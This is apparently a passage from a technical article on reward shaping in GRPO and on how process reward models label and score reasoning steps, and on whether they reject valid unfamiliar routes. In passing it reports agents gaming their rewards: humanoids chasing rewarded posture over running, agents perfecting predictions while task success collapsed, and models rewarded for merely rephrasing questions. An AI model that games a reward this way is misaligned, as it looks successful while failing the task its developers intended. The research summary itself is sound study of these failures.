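*Unpacking Reward Shaping* and similar theory address how much shaping can speed up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) suggests that on a hard control problem the main benefit may be something other than speed. Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. They compared the task's own rewards with two ways of adding three common hints about posture: rewarding good posture directly at every step, or using the same posture scores as potentials.

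Over ten runs each, the potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher return. Its variance between runs was 0.95, against 1.9 for direct rewards and 2.0 for no hints. When Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the potential-based agents kept performing well, while heavier direct rewards made agents pursue the rewarded posture at the expense of running. Rewarding an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

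The robot's height shows how strongly the designer's guess constrained each agent. The target was 0.60 metres. Agents with the direct reward averaged 0.596 metres, and those with the potential-based version averaged 0.639. The hints were still useful, since agents trained without them tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. The guarantee didn't strictly apply, because the team left the discount factor out of the shaping reward to keep training stable.

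### Why exact shaping cancels in GRPO

Basic GRPO doesn't learn state values, so it has no initial value estimates for a potential to change. As with the milestone potentials in the sales-total task, exact shaping also leaves its advantages unchanged, even when the starting potential isn't zero. All attempts in a group begin from the same prompt, so shaping lowers each total by the same Φ(start), and subtracting the group average removes it. This kind of potential therefore can't make the agent more or less likely to find the query, and any effect of shaping must come from a departure from the exact form.

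One common departure is to leave the potential nonzero at the end. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's score of reasoning quality as the potential and sets it to zero for the question, so the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished response. Two equally correct responses can then earn different rewards, which makes the shaping a bonus for reasoning that the scoring model rates highly.

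In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) depart from it in another way. They train a model that can run code on an image, for instance to zoom in. The model answers the question just before the code runs and again afterwards. A wrong answer counts as −1 and a right one as +1, and the tool call's score is the second value minus the first. An attempt that ends correctly therefore scores 2 if the model was wrong before the call and 0 if it was already right. This favors attempts that needed the tool, though the score has a small weight of 0.15. The trained model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best comparable agent. Feng and colleagues present the link to potential-based shaping as a "soundness argument" and don't claim that the guarantee holds under GRPO.

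### When each step gets only its own reward

Other methods credit each step separately. *PGPO* (2026), for example, turns one-step differences in potential into an advantage signal for agents that act over many turns. This can remove the cancellation even when the differences add up to zero. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a minimal example in which the potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so the two steps get credits of +1 and −1. The credits add up to zero, but training still makes the first step more likely and the second less likely.

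Suppose a judge rates the agent's current screen in the sales-total task. The filtered orders page gets 0.4, the exported file 0.6, and the database 0. From the filtered page, the agent can carry on with the export or switch to the query:

| Next step | Change in potential now | Average outcome | Outcome plus all later changes in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | +0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Switch to the database | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

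The last column uses reward-to-go, which credits the step with everything that follows. *UserRL* (2025) tests a discounted form of it. From any state s, the exact shaping rewards still to come add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so both options lose 0.4 and switching keeps its true lead of 0.2. With immediate credit, the export earns 0.2 and the switch loses 0.4. Adding the final outcome to each step's own reward still favors the export, which gets 0.9 while the switch gets 0.5.

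Immediate credit works if the potential is an accurate forecast, which exact shaping doesn't require. If the judge had given the filtered page 0.7 and the database 0.9, their average success rates, switching would have earned +0.2 immediately. *PGPO* estimates its potentials from how groups of attempts fared from shared states, which should work better for states that many attempts have visited than for a route the agent has hardly tried.

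Normalization can make the problem worse. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) rewarded agents for improvements in how well they predicted their next observation. The rewards telescoped (their intermediate terms cancelled), so they could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing a household task in a text-based simulation. But the training code normalized by pooling all the steps in a group of attempts and dividing by the pool's standard deviation. All eleven runs that combined the reward with this normalization collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents' predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to about zero.

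When every attempt in a group fails, the small rewards account for almost all the differences between the attempts' rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up. Cutting the small rewards' weight by a factor of ten made no difference. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate recovered to 51.6%, about the same as the 52.6% without the prediction reward. The invariance theorem did not apply to this scheme because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions.

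The same arithmetic applies to milestone bonuses that an agent keeps. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but four reach one milestone. Whether the bonus is 0.2 or 0.002, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. A bonus too small to change the ranking of routes can therefore still push the agent hard toward the designer's route while it is failing at the task, as it often is early in training.

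### How often the agent sees the alternative

Suppose the starting policy tries the query in 0.5% of attempts. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one query is 1 − 0.995^8, or about 4%. If training goes through the task 20 times and the 0.5% rate doesn't change, there is a 45% chance that the agent never tries the query. The odds are the same in outcome-only training.

In the rare group that does contain a query, the rewards determine whether training favors it. For example, a group might contain one successful query, five successful attempts through the orders page and two failures. With outcome rewards alone, the query gets an advantage of +0.58 and the other seven attempts together get −0.58, so training shifts probability toward the query. Adding the three bonuses of 0.2, for successful attempts only, raises the reward for each orders-page success to 1.6. The query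 still earns 1, which is below the group average of 1.125. Its advantage falls to −0.18, so training makes the agent less likely to take the better route again, even though that route completed the task.

*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if every correct attempt in a group gets the same bonus, GRPO's normalization cancels it. The success-only bonuses therefore change nothing as long as all the successes go through the orders page, but they start to matter when a different solution succeeds.

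### When following a plan makes discovery possible

Worrying about a better route is premature if the agent never succeeds by any route. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) argues that exploring without prior knowledge can be impractical even when the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of states. It finds, through analysis and experiments, that shaping can substantially reduce that number, depending on how good the shaping is.

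AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, is a well-known example of rewarding an agent for following a plan. A game involves thousands of actions, and random play is very unlikely to produce a coherent strategy. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. During reinforcement learning, it also received pseudo-rewards for following the build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) from a human game.

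These rewards measured how closely the agent followed a plan, but the build orders came from many different games, so they exposed the agent to a range of human strategies, including ones it might otherwise have stopped trying. For the sales-total task, a designer could similarly collect records of many employees doing the task and reward the agent for following a different record each time. If even a few of those employees used the database, the agent would regularly practice the query.

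## How process reward models decide what a good step is

A process reward model (PRM) is usually a language model that learns to score steps from labelled examples. It doesn't contain a list of milestones, so any preference for one route must come from the labels or from how the model extends them to steps it has never seen. Developers get the labels in very different ways, and each method tends to mark down a different kind of unfamiliar step.

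### People who check each step

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains 800,000 labels on steps that a language model wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Labellers read the problem and the solution so far, then rated the next step +1, 0 or −1. They had no reference solution to compare the step with.

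To earn +1, a step had to be correct, easy to verify, relevant to what came before and something a smart person might reasonably try. A step that led nowhere could still earn +1 if the dead end wasn't immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts. These criteria leave much more room for a route the designer didn't foresee than a list of milestones does.

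The neutral rating, 0, went mostly to steps that were true but added nothing. If a problem asks for the last digit of 2^10000, working out the first few powers of 2 helps reveal a pattern and deserves +1. Listing more powers after the pattern is clear gets 0. The neutral rating also covered doubtful cases, such as a technically valid but poor suggestion, and developers could decide later whether to count these as good or bad.

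A step could get −1 without being wrong. Under the instructions, labellers had about 30 seconds to check a step and were to mark it bad if they needed pencil and paper, or if it relied on a theorem too obscure to find with a quick search. An unfamiliar but correct step is therefore most at risk when the labeller can't check it quickly. For example, a labeller who had never used a database might well reject a sound query.

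Judging whether a step is useful is also harder than judging whether it is true. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports an audit of step labels for a model that answers questions by searching for documents. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.82 on whether an answer was right but only 0.12 on whether a reasoning step added useful new information.

### A second model that finishes the task

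Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a simple experiment. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a second language model continues the solution from that point N times, and a program checks each final answer. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed:

soft label = (number of correct answers) / N.

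The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Most of their labels came from a 7-billion-parameter model with N = 8. They trained the PRM on the hard labels because these fitted more easily into standard training code.

Labelling a step by whether continuations from it reach the correct answer requires a known final answer but no reference solution. Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels from four continuations by a 13-billion-parameter model were right 85% of the time, while earlier methods that compared steps with reference solutions reached at most 75.6%. Reinforcement learning with the PRM's step scores raised one model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for a reward model that scored only whole solutions.

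The model that writes the continuations can still favor a route. Suppose the agent in the sales-total task starts by connecting to the database, which is valid but unusual. The agent in training gets the right total from there in 9 of 10 tries. The model that writes the continuations has hardly ever written a query, so it succeeds in only 1 of 8 tries from the database, compared with 5 of 8 from the orders page. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a stricter rule than *Math-Shepherd* and counts a first step as positive only if at least half of the continuations succeed. Under that rule, opening the orders page would count as positive and connecting to the database would not.

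| First step | Trained agent's success rate | Soft label | Hard label | Label with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the orders page | 0.7 | 0.625 | 1 | Positive |
| Connect to the database | 0.9 | 0.125 | 1 | Negative |

The soft label is much higher for the orders page than for the database, although the agent does better with the database. This preference comes from which route the labelling model can finish, not from a plan that anyone wrote down.

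The two steps get the same hard label here, but partly by luck. If the labelling model's true success rate from the database is 1 in 8, there is a (7/8)^8, or about 34%, chance that all eight continuations fail and the step is labelled 0. For the orders page, the chance of a 0 is about 0.04%. A PRM that learned from many such labels would score the database step at about 0.66 and the orders page at almost 1. Sampling 32 continuations would cut the database step's chance of a wrong 0 to about 1.4%, but it would also make bad steps more likely to be labelled 1. When Wang, Li and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model, their hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more, which they attributed to such false positives.

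They also found that larger models gave better labels, and that the labels were much worse when the labelling model hadn't seen the test questions in training. They conclude that the labelling model should learn the questions in advance. This makes sense for accuracy, but it means the labels are most reliable where the labelling model already has a way of solving the problem.

A fixed labeller can also become inadequate as the agent improves. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among 256 solutions with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM was more accurate than a majority vote on a 500-problem subset of MATH (37.3% versus 35.1%). Afterwards, it was less accurate (41.1% versus 42.3%). Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model.

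### Correct steps and promising steps

The label of 0.125 could mean that the labelling model failed seven times out of eight after a valid query, or that it recovered once in eight attempts from a bad mistake. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that developers who train PRMs on such labels confuse the chance of eventual success with the correctness of a step. They consider sampled continuations suitable for a value model, which predicts success, but not for a PRM.

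Their experiments suggest that the difference matters. They trained PRMs from the same base model on three kinds of labels and tested them in two ways. When the PRMs had to choose the best of eight solutions, the one trained on labels from continuations did best, with an average accuracy of 65.9% against 64.9% for the one trained on PRM800K's human labels. When they had to find the first mistake in a solution, the PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 on a 100-point scale and the one trained on continuations scored 40.1, even though the human set was less than a third of the size. A PRM trained on labels from a language model that judged each step directly scored 46.5. The second test is the better evidence, because the gap in the first is small and a plain majority vote beat all three PRMs there with 66.2%.

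Neither kind of label is always safer for a route the designer didn't foresee. A labeller who judges correctness and knows databases will accept the query even if another model would finish the task badly from there. But the labeller will also accept the orders page, since both are valid, so the agent has to learn from outcomes that the query is more reliable. A forecast could give the query a higher score directly, but only if it comes from an agent that can use the query well.

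Zhang and colleagues address this problem by keeping a solution for training only if continuations and a judging model agree on where its first error is. This filter kept about 40% of their data, and a PRM trained on that part located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. In the sales-total task, if all eight continuations failed after the query but the judge found nothing wrong, the filter would discard the attempt, so the PRM wouldn't learn from it whether the query is a mistake or acceptable.

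### Progress, measured by a different agent

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, think that a useful step reward should measure neither correctness nor the chance of success by itself. They reward progress, which is how much a step changes the chance of success. A separate policy, called the prover, supplies the estimates. If Q^μ(s,a) is the prover's success rate after step a and V^μ(s) its success rate before it, progress is

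A^μ(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s).

They explain the need to measure progress using beam search, in which a model repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Ranking by the chance of success can keep a step that lowers a strong partial solution's chance by 0.05 and discard one that raises a weak partial solution's chance by 0.20. Scoring by progress separates the merit of a step from that of the partial solution it extends.

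In training, each step is worth

Q^π(s,a) + αA^μ(s,a),

where π is the policy in training and α sets the weight on progress. The prover has to differ from π because A^π is only Q^π minus V^π(s), and V^π(s), like a potential, is the same for every action in a state. Using the agent as its own prover therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as the outcome reward alone.

A very strong prover doesn't help either. If it can solve the problem from almost anywhere, its success rate barely changes after a step, whether the step is good or useless. Setlur and colleagues found that rewarding steps for a strong prover's chance of success afterward, rather than for the change in that chance, produced models that only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem from a rephrased question, so rephrasing scored highly.

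A good prover's success rate therefore has to vary with the steps the policy actually takes, and the steps that raise it should mostly be ones that also raise the policy's own success rate. One option is to use the policy itself as the prover, but give it K attempts and count a success if any of them works. This raises a success rate of q to 1 − (1 − q)^K. Two steps with success rates of 5% and 15% differ by 10 percentage points. With K = 4, the rates become about 19% and 48%, a gap of 29 points. With K = 32, they become about 81% and 99%, and the gap shrinks to 18 points. The average value of the hard label in *Math-Shepherd* follows the same formula, so a label based on eight continuations estimates how often a labeller with eight tries would succeed at least once.

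The experiments tested Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. Beam search with progress-based scores was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. For the smallest model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

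Reinforcement learning with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models gave similar results. Accuracy was over 7% higher than with outcome rewards, and training was about six times as sample-efficient. The weaker 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for both models, even though each soon overtook it. The smaller model had a higher pass@k than its outcome-trained version for every k up to 128, and the outcome-trained version fell below the starting model from k = 64 onward. With beam search, the new policy solved problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts.

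The results from Setlur and colleagues are good evidence that step scores can widen the range of problems a model solves. They attribute this to useful steps earning a positive score even in a failed attempt, whereas outcome training discourages every step of that attempt. However, their tests don't sort solutions by route, and an unfamiliar route can still score lower than a familiar one.

Suppose the labelling model from the sales-total task acts as the prover and succeeds 60% of the time when it starts from the beginning of the task. Opening the orders page raises that rate to 62.5%, so the step's progress is +0.025. Connecting to the database lowers it to 12.5%, so that step's progress is −0.475. With α = 1, opening the orders page scores 0.7 + 0.025 = 0.725 for the agent, and connecting to the database scores 0.9 − 0.475 = 0.425. Connecting to the database scores higher only if α is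 below 0.4. If the agent then reports the correct total, the prover's success rate rises from 12.5% to 100%, but the reporting step gets the credit for that gain, rather than the earlier choice of the database.

Setlur and colleagues warn on theoretical grounds against provers that disagree with the policy, but their condition averages over the steps the policy takes. If the agent tries the database in 0.5% of attempts, a prover can be badly wrong about it and still look well matched to the policy.

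### Scores learned from final answers

A fixed prover or labeller doesn't learn from the agent's successes. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, avoids this by updating its process reward model throughout training, using only final results. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which shows that a model trained to predict whether whole answers are correct can also score every token.

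The method needs two language models that start out the same. One, the reference model, stays fixed. The other, π_φ, learns. As *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) sets it out, the score for token y_t after the preceding text s_t is

r_t = β log(π_φ(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)),

where β is a constant. If training has made a token twice as likely as it is under the reference model, the token earns about 0.69β. If training has halved its probability, it loses the same amount. The sum of these scores, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, is the predicted probability that the answer is correct, and training fits that prediction to the actual results.

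According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), each training round in PRIME begins with new attempts by the agent. The PRM scores the tokens in these attempts, and PRIME then updates the PRM based on whether the attempts succeeded. If the agent starts to succeed with database queries, the PRM can learn to score those queries well, even if no labelling model could have finished them.

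The reward model learns how useful a query is only if the agent tries it. Before then, the query's score depends on its resemblance to text from earlier successes and failures. A query that looks like the malformed commands in failed attempts may score badly for that reason alone. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* also points out that training fits only the total for a finished answer, but the method then uses partial totals to score unfinished ones. Many ways of dividing the credit among tokens give the same total, so accurate predictions of success don't guarantee sensible scores for each step.

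Step labels don't necessarily fix this. When *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* added step labels from *Math-Shepherd*, its PRM got no better at picking correct solutions.

### Labels without annotators in 2026

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* removes even the final answers. It takes a solution, inserts a plus sign after each step up to some point and a minus sign after the next, and asks how probable a language model finds those marks. For a first error at step j, the score is

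log p_j⁻ + Σ log p_t⁺,

where the sum runs over the steps before j. If there is no error, only the sum remains, and it covers every step. Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.3 after the second and 0.9 after the third. Marking all three as correct scores −1.41, while placing the first error at step 2 scores −0.46, so the method favors the second reading. A new PRM then learns to predict high-scoring error positions, with many solutions scored together because the language model judges better with other examples in view.

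This method risks marking a step as wrong because the language model finds it implausible, given its pretraining and the other solutions in the batch. The paper still reports that the same model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first error when it judged solutions together rather than separately.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses final answers to train a model to judge steps. The model reads a finished attempt, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. It is rewarded only when that last prediction is correct. Checking the steps carefully helps the model predict correctly, so its step labels improve too. Training on 3,200 labelled attempts raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first error in mathematics solutions from 60.3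 to 85.2, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels.

Their theory gives a lower bound on how much the written reasoning Z must reveal about the true step labels Y:

I(Z;Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y,R).

R is what the model represents before it starts reasoning, and D is the true outcome. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome still is at that point. The second depends on the model's error rate, P_e, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain even if every step label were known. In mathematics the third term is usually small, because a solution with only valid steps gets the right answer. An agent can make a wrong click and recover, or act sensibly and still fail, so its step labels determine much less of the outcome. On a benchmark of agent attempts, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

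The model could also learn a shortcut. If most database queries in the training attempts came from an agent that was bad at them, marking queries as errors would help the model predict failure, and the reward would reinforce this marking.

Formal proof checkers are a stricter alternative. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line of code for Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and labels the step by whether the code passes. In one of its examples, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but it is labeled incorrect because the Lean line names the relevant lemma in a form that the installed library doesn't accept.

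### Where a step ends and where labelling stops

All these methods except PRIME's token-level score depend on someone deciding what counts as a step. Lightman and colleagues and Setlur and colleagues start a new step at each line break, while Zhang and colleagues use blank lines. The number of steps can affect the score of a whole solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct, which slightly penalises longer solutions. If every step gets 0.98, a solution with eight steps scores 0.85. Splitting the same solution into sixteen shorter lines, with 0.98 for each, would lower its score to 0.72.

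*Math-Shepherd* instead uses the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. This removes the direct penalty for length, but one unfamiliar step can then give the whole solution a low score. A database query may also filter, add up and select the month in a single line. An error in any part makes the whole step wrong, whereas an agent using the orders page would still get credit for the parts it did correctly.

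Developers also disagree about how to treat the steps after the first mistake. In the second phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first mistake. Zhang and colleagues delete the later steps from their training data. To train a PRM as a baseline for its own method, *AutoPRM* (2024) had annotators work from a standard solution and marked everything after the first significant error as incorrect.

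Stopping the labels at the first mistake saves effort, and it is often unclear what "correct" means after that point. But language models that reason at length often make a mistake, notice it and repair it. An agent might misspell the name of a database table, read the error message, correct the query and report the right total. The *AutoPRM* rule labels the corrected query as incorrect because it comes after the misspelling. If the labels stop at the misspelling or the later steps are removed, the PRM gets no example of the repair. This is likely to hurt new routes most, since an agent makes more mistakes when it is working out how to do something.

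In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) define a wrong state as one from which the attempt can no longer reach the correct answer. They train a model on the *Math-Shepherd* labels to estimate h(t), the probability of entering such a state at step t if all the earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is log(1 − h(t)), which is never positive, so a later repair can't offset the penalty for a mistake. If h = 0.02 at every step, an eight-step solution gets a total reward of about −0.16 and a two-step solution gets about −0.04. The paper derives this reward from potential-based shaping, but its potential doesn't return to zero at the end, so the longer solution keeps the larger penalty.

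## How often process reward models reject valid steps

A PRM that has never seen a repaired mistake in training may mark down an attempt that goes wrong and then recovers. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond the First Error* with two sets of mathematics solutions, all ending in the right answer. Every step was correct in the first set, while each solution in the second contained a mistake that was later corrected. Three open PRMs judged whether each solution was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Acceptance fell from 93% to 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B and from 79% to 27% for the Math-Shepherd PRM.

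Self-correction is only a partial stand-in for a new strategy, because a self-corrected solution contains a mistake and a strategy the designer didn't foresee may not. After the mistake, the model may also return to the textbook method. The drop may partly reflect style, since self-corrected solutions tend to be long and full of second thoughts, and PRMs trained on shorter solutions have rarely seen that style.

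Even the 88% acceptance rate is hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on how the step scores are combined. If a solution passes only when its lowest-scoring step passes, a PRM that judged every step perfectly would reject the whole second set, so accepting 88% of it would mean missing most of the mistakes. If only the last step's score counts, a perfect PRM would accept the whole set.

Yang and colleagues' remedy applies more directly to new solution routes. Their training labels count a step after a mistake as correct if it repairs the mistake or introduces a new, error-free approach, and as incorrect if it builds on the mistake. In a separate test, the resulting PRM accepted 81% of the correct steps, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct. The same model wrote the training and test solutions, which probably raised both figures.

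### Acceptance rates for single steps

That separate test used 800 solutions, with step labels from a language model and human annotators. Two larger benchmarks insert errors on purpose. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, took solutions that had passed automatic checks and had GPT-4o add flaws, which gave them 2,995 solutions with about three wrong steps out of nine. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, did the same with correct solutions from PRM800K and ended up with 6,216 test cases and 83,456 step labels. The shares of correct steps that each PRM accepted vary widely:

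| PRM | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97.2% | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 37.6% | 73.3% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 35.1% | 22.7% | 30.1% or 88.5% |

The Skywork figures are uncertain because Song and colleagues report 30.1% in one comparison but 88.5% in their full results. The 22.7% from Li and colleagues may have the same problem as the 30.1%, because they appear to have used the evaluation software that Song and colleagues released.

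The choice of cut-off may partly explain why valid steps are rejected. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, while Qwen's locates the first error. Skywork's PRM can therefore score a valid step at 0.4 because the problem is hard and the chance of a correct answer is only 40%. With a cut-off of 0.5, that step would count as rejected. The estimated chance of success should also fall after an inserted error, even if the next step is sound in itself.

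The source of the labels doesn't determine how strict a PRM is. Yang and colleagues tested a second model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. It accepted 99.4% of correct steps, compared with 37.6% for the original model, though only 61% of the steps it accepted were correct. When they had two models label the same 1,000 solutions using the *Math-Shepherd* method, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

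A strict PRM does not necessarily favor one solution route over another. When each PRM picked the best of 64 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH, Math-Shepherd's choices were right 77.8% of the time and Qwen's 77.6%, despite the large gap in how many correct steps they accepted. The choice depends only on how a PRM ranks the solutions, so marking them all down equally does not change it.

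Li and colleagues offer some evidence that Qwen's PRM judges certain kinds of steps less reliably than others. It scored close to 80 out of 100 on flaws in steps that combine earlier conclusions, but below 60 on flaws in steps that break a problem into parts. They suspect that training data contain too few examples of the second type. Poor judgement of these steps matters because solvers often commit to a route when they break up a problem. But the score combines false rejections with false approvals, and Qwen's PRM makes far more false approvals.

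Their result for Math-Shepherd bears more directly on false rejection. Its PRM tended to place errors earlier in a solution than they occurred, and Li and colleagues infer that it often rejects correct steps near the start. If a search drops an attempt at that point, the agent never tests whether the route would have worked.

### Several correct solutions to the same problem

One test by Song and colleagues comes closer to the question of alternative routes. They had QwQ, a language model trained to reason at length, write several solutions to each problem, and they filtered out the wrong or unreasonable ones. The remaining 165 solutions had no wrong steps and averaged 14 steps each. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 99.7 out of 100, Skywork's 93.2 and Math-Shepherd's 86.1. The average for 14 open PRMs was 95.3, and human judges scored 96.2 on a sample.

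These scores count against the idea that PRMs generally recognise one solution and reject the rest. They are weaker evidence that PRMs can judge an unfamiliar solution, because a model that approved every step would get a perfect score. MetaMath-13B, a general mathematics model that Song and colleagues prompted to act as a judge, scored 99.5 on this test but caught only 6.3% of the wrong steps in the benchmark as a whole. QwQ's alternative solutions may also differ from each other but still use methods that are common in the PRM's training data.

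None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of novelty. A test that did would pair solutions to the same problem, similar in length and difficulty, with one using a common method and the other a rare one. Experts would confirm that both were correct, and researchers would then measure the difference in rejection rates.

*EST-PRM* (2026) runs a related but different test by varying the form of the reasoning. It alters 4,687 reasoning chains without changing their final answers, then compares the scores of five PRMs before and after. The main failures it reports are inflated scores. For example, Qwen's PRM had an inflation rate of 47.6% under a change to the steps that the paper calls step inflation. These results show that form affects the scores, but give little reason to think that an unusual form usually lowers them.

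Song and colleagues also count some valid steps as errors. In one of their examples, a solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 and then repeats the calculation to confirm it. The repeat is correct, but they label it wrong because it is redundant. Qwen's PRM accepted 96.5% of the steps labelled wrong for redundancy, which lowers its benchmark score. That tolerance could be useful for an agent on an unfamiliar solution path, because the agent has good reason to check its work. Song and colleagues, however, suggest training PRMs to tolerate less redundancy.

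### Plausible wrong steps and the cut-off

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that false approval is a more serious fault than false rejection. On PRMBench, Qwen's PRM approved 69.3% of the steps labelled wrong and rejected fewer than 5% of the correct ones. Without redundant and circular steps, the false approval rate would still be about 62%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, so a PRM that learns to predict one label at a time tends towards approval.

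PRISM instead trains the PRM to score the correct step higher in each pair of possible next steps. On PRMBench, false approvals fell to 47.1%, while false rejections rose to 12.7%.

Some trade of this sort is hard to avoid because the scores of valid and wrong steps overlap. Suppose a PRM scores 100 valid steps and 100 wrong ones, and a program accepts every step at or above a cut-off. With invented numbers, the results might be:

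| Cut-off | Valid, accepted | Valid, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 25 | 75 |

Raising the cut-off catches 35 more wrong steps but rejects 15 more valid ones. Those 15 are the lowest-scoring valid steps that passed before. In the sales-total task, a PRM trained on labels from eight continuations would score connecting to the database at about 0.66 and opening the orders page at almost 1. Both steps pass at 0.5, but only opening the orders page passes at 0.8. A stricter cut-off can therefore block the unfamiliar route without affecting the familiar one.

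PRISM changes the scores as well as the balance between accepting wrong steps and rejecting valid ones. Agrawal and colleagues report a better trade-off between these errors than the original PRM's across a range of cut-offs. On the test with several correct solutions, the score fell from 99.7 to 98.7 by the last stage of training, so PRISM's extra strictness had little effect on how it scored those alternatives.

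One part of the method could still penalize shortcuts. To get more training pairs, Agrawal and colleagues move a later step of a solution to an earlier point and label it wrong there because it comes too soon. Their example is writing down the root of a quadratic equation before doing the simplifications. The root may be right, but PRISM learns to score it below the expected next step. PRISM could give a low score to a database query that produces the monthly total in one step for the same reason.

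They defend the extra false rejections with a theorem about Best-of-N selection, in which a model samples N solutions and a grader picks one it approves. Let p be the share of samples that are correct and α the grader's false approval rate. If the grader never rejects a correct solution, accuracy with very many samples approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

When 20% of the model's solutions are correct (p = 0.2) and the grader approves half of the wrong ones (α = 0.5), the chance that an approved solution is correct never exceeds one third, however many solutions the model samples. False rejections do less damage. If the grader rejects half the correct solutions but approves no wrong ones, the chance that it approves at least one correct solution is about 97% with 32 samples and approaches 100% with more.

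The theorem assumes that samples are independent and that every correct solution has the same chance of rejection. The second assumption fails when the grader rejects correct solutions more often because their route is unfamiliar. Suppose an agent uses the orders page for 90% of its attempts at the sales total and the query for 10%, and that the orders page gives the right total 70% of the time and the query 90%, as usual. The grader accepts 95% of correct orders-page attempts, 20% of correct queries and no wrong attempts. Best-of-N will still almost always return the right total. But queries make up 12.5% of the correct attempts and only about 3% of the accepted ones, so an agent trained on accepted attempts would see far fewer examples of the better route. If a problem can be solved only by a method that the grader always rejects, extra samples don't help.

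The training results are mixed. Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each PRM. On grade-school problems, the model trained with PRISM scored 42.5%, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with Qwen's original PRM, even though PRISM rejects more valid steps. On olympiad problems, the PRISM-trained model scored 4.0% and the other 5.0%, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion about unusual methods.

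### Graders with a reference answer or solution

Many graders compare an attempt with a reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic grading. One of them, an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, found that 38.5% were correct. The checkers had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation, not because of the solution method.

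Grading a proof against a reference solution is harder than checking a final answer, because the grader must decide whether a different method is sound. If the proof omits a step from the reference, the grader may mistake the omission for a gap. Results on final answers are only weak evidence of how often graders make this mistake.

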